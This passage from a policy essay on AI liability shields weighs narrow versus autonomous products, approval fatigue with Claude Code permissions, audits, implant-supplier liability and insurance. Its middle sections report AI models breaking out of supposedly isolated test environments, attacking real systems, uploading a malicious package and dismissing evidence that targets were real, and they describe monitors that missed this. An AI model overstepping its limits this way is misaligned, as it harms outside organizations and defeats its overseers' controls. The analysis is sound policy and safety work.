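| Open-ended agent | No | No | Neither |

Aguirre's shield requires only one of the two conditions. The chat assistant and the invoice tool therefore both qualify if the agency judges products, but nothing qualifies if it judges the model.

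Aguirre's wording suggests judging the model. The developer trained this model for general use, so it isn't narrow. It isn't passive either, because connecting it to a browser and an email account is a modest modification that would make it an agent.

On this strict reading, the developer would gain no protection by restricting the software it builds around the model. It would have to train a separate model for invoices, which might cost more and read invoices less well. If the agency judged products instead, the developer could qualify by putting a cheap layer of software around the model that a customer might be able to remove.

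Testing the model alone wouldn't be enough either, because its abilities depend on the software around it. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark operator's standard software and 99.9% with a different setup, according to EconoTimes. An agency that used only the standard software would have badly underestimated the model.

A legislature could apply the safe harbor to claims about particular products instead of to the underlying model. A developer might sell a restricted invoice tool and an open-ended agent, both built on the same model. The victim would have to prove negligence if the invoice tool paid the wrong supplier, but the developer would be strictly liable if the agent emptied somebody's account. This would give the developer a reason to sell the restricted product where it was good enough.

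The safe harbor should apply only if the customer cannot remove the restriction. A developer can prevent removal when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when it publishes the model's weights. The statute would also have to address combinations of narrow tools. A customer could connect one that reads email to another that writes contracts and a third that sends payments, and end up with something close to an open-ended agent.

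### How a limit lapses after approval

Each step that makes a tool more autonomous can look minor. A company that buys the invoice tool might let it email suppliers about missing bills, then let it agree to new payment dates, and then raise the $5,000 limit because the tool has made no mistakes. The company might also retrain the model on its old contracts to negotiate prices. By then the tool is neither narrow nor passive, and the developer might not know about the changes.

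A limit that depends on human approval can fail even if the product doesn't change. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests.

That figure proves little by itself, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals on a coding project. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the participant approved it. 143 participants, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. The night manager in the warehouse, with forty requests on his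 screen, would be close to that 50-request mark.

Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites earlier Anthropic research in which new users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while those who had used the product for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Users seem to supervise less as they gain experience, as drivers do when their cars rarely make mistakes.

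Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The result also fits the experiments in which doctors accepted wrong advice from AI.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject plans more for taste than for safety, but they are evidently reading them. A confirmation step would probably work better if the night manager reviewed one plan each evening and the occasional shutdown instead of forty requests a night.

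The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. About 10% would have got past both the check and the testers. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the check the default for most individual and team subscribers.

Replacing human approvals with an automated check makes Claude Code more autonomous and, on this evidence, safer. But if a liability shield rewarded passive systems, a developer that wanted it would have a reason to keep the human approvals, even if they caught one in seven dangerous commands and the automated check caught six in seven. A condition based on how many dangerous actions get through, whether a person or a program checks them, would avoid this problem.

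Data from real use shows a difference in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who choose different modes may also do different kinds of work.

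### A boundary that was not there

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions in each test said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left it connected. Anthropic's September report covers four such incidents, involving four different models in runs of 10 to 34 hours.

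In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Everyone involved had relied on the environments being isolated, but nobody had properly checked that they were. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic was also slow to learn that the limit had failed. It searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents in July. That search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. A company with fewer records, or less interest in searching them, might never have found the incidents.

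Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it wrote that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. An instruction about what is off limits therefore works only if the model interprets its situation honestly.

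The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products, and the models were instructed to attack something. Anthropic thinks similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But its pre-release tests had not revealed that the models could misbehave this seriously, and a developer would use that kind of test as evidence in a safety case.

The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic analyzed in depth. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Automated supervision may work better than supervision by a tired human, but it can fail in different ways.

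Newer models seem to stay within limits more reliably. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI reports that in a similar test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic and OpenAI each designed their own tests, and a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

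An isolated network would not have prevented every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model used it to take unauthorized actions. Because the access was intentional, the limit had to be on what the model did with it.

### What the limits would achieve if they held

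The incidents also illustrate why a narrow or passive system should be easier to control. A model that works alone for 34 hours makes many decisions before anyone reviews them. A chat assistant can't break into anything by itself, so a person has to carry out each step and can stop at any point. The invoice tool can act, but only in a few ways, so its developer can test most of them and block payments to unfamiliar accounts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel generally reject full autonomy as a goal because it means the person an agent works for loses control of it.

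One objection to limits on autonomy is that people can misuse a system that never acts by itself, by acting on its answers. Examples are the virology expert system that worries Aguirre and a passive model that can explain how to attack computer networks. Limits on autonomy still make an attacker do more of the work, and they would prevent the attacker from running a thousand agents at once. But a passive system may be enough to let someone do harm if what they mainly lack is knowledge.

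Another objection is that a useful tool tends to become an agent, because its users want it to do more of the work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. The most productive customers may have been the first to adopt it, so the check's own effect could be smaller. The self-driving company Nuro lets research agents work overnight and reviews the results in the morning. The payroll company Gusto adopted the check because its engineers were so tired of approving requests that they had begun bypassing permissions entirely.

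Strict liability for agents would make them more expensive, as Aguirre intends. It would not stop customers from loosening the limits, because his rule exempts end users. A developer could deter this by closing the accounts of customers who do it, but would risk losing them to a rival. The objection is strongest for work such as programming, where delay is expensive and mistakes are usually reversible. A hospital or a bank may prefer a tool that waits for approval, because a single mistake can cost more than it would save from a year of faster work.

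### What an auditor could verify today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The paper recommends Level 2, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only Level 4 would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The paper's many contributors include Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about liability.

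An approval of a narrow or passive system would therefore rest partly on trust. This table applies that conclusion, and the evidence on approvals and failed boundaries, to the claims a developer might make:

| Developer's claim | What an auditor could establish now |
|---|---|
| The product has only these tools and permissions | Mostly verifiable, by inspecting the settings and trying to exceed them |
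| It cannot reach the internet | Verifiable for one installation on one day, by trying to connect from inside |
| People review its risky actions | Measurable, by planting dangerous requests and counting how many they approve |
| It performs only one kind of task | Possible to disprove, but not to prove |
| It stays passive after modest modification | Possible to disprove, and usually false if it contains a capable general model |
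| It will respect its limits in unfamiliar situations | Partly testable, but the 2026 incidents surprised a developer that tests for this |
| Customers have not changed it | Possible to monitor on the developer's servers, but not after customers download the weights |

The claims near the top of the table are about the product, so a safe harbor based on product features would be much easier to audit. But a condition that is easy to check may still do little to reduce harm, as with the debt cap in mortgage lending. For example, an auditor could confirm that the invoice tool has only three permissions without learning whether those three are dangerous.

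The auditor's independence matters too. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with wide access to records and staff. An agency granting safe harbors would need at least as much access, and the right to publish its findings without the developer's approval.

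Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI. A developer might sell only a passive chat assistant while running the same model internally as an agent. Auditors who certified only the product would miss that danger. The paper does recommend safe harbors, but for researchers and auditors who investigate AI companies in good faith.

The paper warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It recommends that findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, Anthropic announced the new default for Claude Code on August 7, 2026, and it began to take effect on August 14. An August 1 certificate stating that a person approves each risky command by default would have been out of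 date in two weeks.

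## Implant suppliers, AI developers and what a shield is worth to each

Even if auditors could verify that a system is narrow or passive, a developer would accept that limit only if the legal protection were worth more than the limit would cost it. Companies that supplied materials for medical implants in the 1990s faced a similar but easy choice. They earned almost nothing from implants and feared enormous legal bills, so they left the market until Congress shielded them from liability. AI developers could lose billions of dollars in sales by limiting their agents, and lawsuits over accidents have so far been a small threat by comparison.

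### Why suppliers left the implant market

In the 1980s an American company called Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek, facing many lawsuits, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a polymer. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses.

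Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company earned a few thousand dollars from it in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but spent ten years and more than $40 million on its defense. In the same period, recipients of silicone breast implants sued the silicone suppliers.

The lawsuits alarmed companies that supplied materials for every kind of implant. Polymer suppliers earned about $5 from implants for every $100,000 they earned from other industries. DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and about 60% of the suppliers in one survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the suppliers that kept selling required customers to promise to cover any legal costs and to prove they had the money or insurance to do so.

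Galasso and Luo used patents to measure the effect on new implants. They used a program to search patents for implant terms, and counted a patent category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They compared implant categories with other medical device categories from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the failure of those products could have reduced innovation by itself. After 1990, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected if it had kept pace with other devices, a drop of 36%.

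Hospital data showed no significant fall in implant operations compared with other procedures, which suggests that frightened patients refusing implants did not cause the drop in patenting. Patenting also fell more among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not fall, presumably because implants were a small part of its business. The study estimates that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure is illustrative and doesn't fully count injuries that may have been avoided because there were fewer new devices.

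### The 1998 shield

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. No court had ever found implant suppliers liable, according to the Domestic Policy Council's *Statement of the President* (1998), a draft of President Clinton's signing statement. But the suppliers feared that defending themselves would cost far more than they could earn.

Under the U.S. Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers* (2000), a patient can hold a supplier liable only if the supplier counts as the implant's manufacturer, acted as its seller, or caused the harm by delivering material that failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications. A court can also hold a supplier liable if it shares an owner with a manufacturer that cannot pay. This stops a company from putting its implant business in a subsidiary with no money and claiming the shield for itself. An AI law would need a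 similar rule for developers that move their riskiest agents into a poorly funded subsidiary.

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act lets implant suppliers ask a court to dismiss a case early, which reduces the legal bills they feared most. They still have some costs, and *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, by the insurer Medmarc, warns companies that the law does not give them absolute immunity. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it in five cases and won all five.

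Four or five years after the Act passed, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance and stronger promises to cover their costs.

The Act probably did not lead suppliers to redesign anything. A company that sold bulk plastic and left the design of implants to others already met the conditions, so it had to change almost nothing to qualify for the shield. The case supports Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument that limiting liability can draw useful firms into a market. It offers much less evidence about whether a company would give up a profitable feature in return for protection.

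Like DuPont, some AI developers sell a general-purpose product to many small companies that could go bankrupt after an accident. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers might withdraw from the riskiest uses. Strict liability might therefore lead the developer of the warehouse agent to stop serving refrigerated warehouses, if they were a tiny part of its business, but keep selling the same autonomous agent to everyone else.

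### When a limited design pays

A developer gains by limiting its design to qualify for a shield if

p × H × s > R + Q.

Here p is the yearly chance of a disaster, H is what the developer would owe for it without the shield, and s is the share of that expected payment that the shield removes. R is the yearly revenue the developer loses by limiting the product, and Q is the yearly cost of qualifying for the shield, such as the cost of preparing a safety case.

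Suppose, using invented figures, that a $10 billion disaster has a 0.5% chance each year and the shield removes 60% of the expected payment. The developer expects to pay $50 million a year without the shield, so the shield saves it $30 million a year. If limiting the product costs $2 billion a year in revenue, the developer will keep the product as it is, even if qualifying costs nothing else. A more generous shield would not change this, because even full immunity could save only $50 million a year.

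The table shows how likely the disaster would have to be for the developer to break even. The last column assumes that the developer keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit. Losing $2 billion in revenue would then cost it $500 million, because a developer that sells less also spends less on computing.

| Size of harm | Yearly saving at a 0.5% chance | Break-even chance if the limit costs $2 billion | Break-even chance if it costs $500 million |
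|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $30 million | 33% | 8.3% |
| $300 billion | $900 million | 1.1% | 0.28% |

At a 0.5% yearly chance, the shield is worth taking only for the $300 billion harm, and only if the assumption about profit holds and the developer could pay $300 billion.

A shield is more likely to change a product's design if customers don't value autonomy much. With a working confirmation step, the warehouse agent still causes an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Suppose its developer could avoid paying for that loss by selling a version that only recommends changes to the manager. The developer would switch if the warehouse paid $5,000 a year less for this version, but not if it paid $50,000 less. Carmakers similarly had little revenue to lose when they dropped Level 3 systems that few customers wanted.

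The formula also assumes that managers weigh a legal risk by its expected cost. Mortgage lenders gave up more business than the expected cost of lawsuits seemed to justify, so a shield can be worth more to a nervous company than the formula implies. But Hyperdimensional argues that managers tend to put the risk of catastrophes aside because the costs are so extreme. If so, a shield against catastrophic liability may be worth even less to them than the table suggests.

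### The revenue from autonomous agents

A loss of $2 billion a year is plausible for a leading developer. Anthropic told investors that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion and that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). According to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had risen by $10 billion in a month to about $81 billion by October 31, and 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year.

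These figures cover the whole company and don't show how much of the revenue comes from agents. But if agents brought in only a tenth of the $81 billion, losing a quarter of those sales would cost about $2 billion a year.

Anthropic also needs continued growth to pay its bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About half falls due by the end of 2030. A company with such commitments has a strong reason not to restrict a product that customers want.

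Demand across the industry is growing quickly too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. It also cites forecasts that agents will handle trillions of dollars in transactions by 2030.

Autonomy can also cost a developer sales. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Some of these leaders might prefer a limited agent, so a developer that limited its agent would give up less revenue. The loss would also be smaller if rivals limited their agents at the same time, since customers could not switch to a more autonomous one.

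Lawsuits over accidents are a small expense compared with this revenue. The $243 million Florida verdict against Tesla is a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate. Hyperdimensional notes that Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over the iPhone's battery software. Suits alleging that chatbots contributed to deaths could eventually cost more. AI companies can also owe large sums for copying books and other training material, but a shield for limited autonomy would not affect those claims.

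### Harms larger than the company can pay

The judgment-proof problem also makes a shield worth less, because a developer gains nothing from protection against damages it could not pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. If the developer in the table could pay only $50 billion, then at a 0.5% chance of the $300 billion harm, the shield would save it $150 million a year instead of $900 million. The shield therefore loses much of its value for disasters large enough to justify a costly limit.

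Anthropic would need almost four years of revenue at the October rate to pay a $300 billion judgment, even if it had no other expenses. Smaller developers could pay much less.

Shavell shows that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the developer of the warehouse agent has only $225,000 and must decide whether to spend $10,000 a year on the confirmation step, which cuts the risk from 5% to 1%.

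| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the step | Expected yearly cost with the step | Does it add the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $11,250 | $12,250 | No |
| Negligence | $11,250 | $10,000 | Yes |

Without the step, the developer has a 5% chance of losing everything under either rule. Under strict liability, the step reduces that chance to 1%. Under negligence, taking reasonable care removes the liability entirely, so the step is worth its cost. A shield that moves a poorly funded developer from strict liability back to negligence could therefore make it more careful. In this example, though, the shield has that effect only if the developer has between $200,000 and $250,000. A richer developer takes the step under both rules, and a poorer one takes it under neither.

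### Proof, contracts and punishment

A shield is worth even less when causation is hard to prove. Hyperdimensional points out that proving software caused a physical harm is often difficult. If victims of the $10 billion disaster could prove their case only half the time, the shield would save $15 million a year, and the break-even chance at a $2 billion loss would double to 67%. Some harms may never lead to a successful suit. Weil gives the example of a developer that pushes rivals to release their own products carelessly by publishing information about its system. Someone hurt by a rival's product could not plausibly sue the first developer.

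Contracts can move the cost to someone else. The wholesaler never agreed to the developer's terms, so it could still sue, but the developer could require the warehouse operator to reimburse any resulting losses, as implant suppliers required of their customers. The developer would then have less use for a shield, provided the operator could pay. Cloud computing firms, by contrast, routinely agree to cover their customers' losses from low-risk uses, according to Hyperdimensional. An AI developer that made such promises would increase its own exposure, and a statutory shield against tort claims would not necessarily release it from those promises.

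Punitive damages made Tesla's bill in the Florida case about 5.7 times as large. If they multiplied the payment for the $10 billion disaster by the same factor, and the shield removed 60% of the larger sum, it would save about $170 million a year, still less than a tenth of the $2 billion in lost revenue.

Personal liability is harder to include in the formula because an executive facing prison may accept a limit that is bad for shareholders. But Aguirre's version covers only gross negligence and willful misconduct, so an executive who could document reasonable care would have much less reason to give up an autonomous product.

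### What insurers cover

Most insurance for AI agents is "silent", according to Trout and colleagues. A company's existing cyber, professional or general liability policy may cover an accident simply because it doesn't exclude AI. If the warehouse developer's ordinary policy would pay for the fish, and the insurer hasn't raised the premium to account for the agent, the developer saves little by qualifying for a shield.

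Insurers have begun to exclude these losses from coverage, so companies must bear them themselves. A shield is therefore worth more to a company that can afford to pay, but the lack of insurance can leave victims with nothing if the company can't.

Insurers also seem to know little about the risks they already cover. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Past claims are a poor guide to future losses because agents' abilities change quickly. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

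Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit cover for AI agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, by 2030. They say this would require the industry to share data on incidents and agree on standards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market's growth, but the report has contributors from universities, large insurers and AI developers. Even their optimistic forecast is far below $300 billion. For catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, bonds that pay out after a disaster, or government support.

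Insurers could also reward limited designs without any new law. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test agents before setting a premium and charge less for systems with better safeguards. A developer would then save money each year by adding a confirmation step that worked, whether or not a statute recognized it.

### Ways to make a shield worth more

Supporters of Aguirre's approach can reply that these calculations mostly describe present law, and that a legislature can raise baseline liability before offering a shield from it. Strict liability would help, but the example's $50 million expected payment already assumes that the developer must pay for the disaster. If the shield still removed 60% of liability, total expected payments would have to reach about $3.3 billion a year to justify losing $2 billion in revenue.

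Frequent smaller accidents could add up to that amount more easily than one rare disaster. Aguirre's version of strict liability covers harm of any size, so a shield from it would be worth more than a shield from the ARCH Act's rule, which covers only catastrophes. Aguirre's version would also make developers pay for more of the accidents that courts and insurers already understand.

Greater liability can lead companies to make safer products, according to a later study of medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits over a category of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the company being sued was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in that category. New applications recovered soon after the cases ended, and the decline did not spread to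 other categories. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries.

The jaw implant lawsuits had a more harmful effect, perhaps because the supplier being sued earned almost nothing from the product and did not design it. The developer of a general AI model is like a company that designs its own product, but it also resembles a supplier because it may know little about how a customer uses the model.

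Mandatory insurance would partly solve the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then cuts the premium by $500, whereas the same precaution would save an uninsured person only $100 in expected liability.

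This works only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. If it can't, the premium stays the same however the customer behaves, and insurance weakens the incentive to take care. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need to test how well a confirmation step works. Shavell also warns that insurance requirements can exclude people who cannot afford the premium even though their activity would do more good than harm, and small AI developers could be among them.

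A premium also appears in the budget every year, so managers can't easily ignore it. But developers can buy only as much cover as insurers are willing to provide. And at a 0.5% yearly chance of a total loss, a $5 billion policy would cost about $25 million a year before the insurer's expenses, which is too little to outweigh $2 billion in sales.

Government support could fill the gap, but if it were free, it would lower the developer's baseline liability and make a shield less attractive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cap like the one for nuclear plants could encourage AI companies to voluntarily adopt strict safety standards. It also points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself. A cap is attractive only to a company that expects to owe more than the cap.

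Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should make its developer pay punitive damages for the larger risk. His reason is that after a catastrophe, the victims might be unable to collect, or there might be no working courts. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 might qualify if an affected organization sued and showed that the same behavior could have done far more damage.

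The effect of liability for near misses depends on how many occur for each catastrophe. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion per case. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, it could pay up to $10 trillion, so even an enormous risk would affect its decisions. With only ten, it could pay up to $100 billion. Courts would also have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster, and Weil says researchers still need to develop reliable ways to do this.

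Any of these measures could lead developers to move to a country with weaker rules. Weil thinks this danger is limited because a foreign developer would still be liable for harm in countries with strict laws, although victims might struggle to collect if the developer had no assets in those countries. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get government approval before they release a model, as drug companies must for a new drug.
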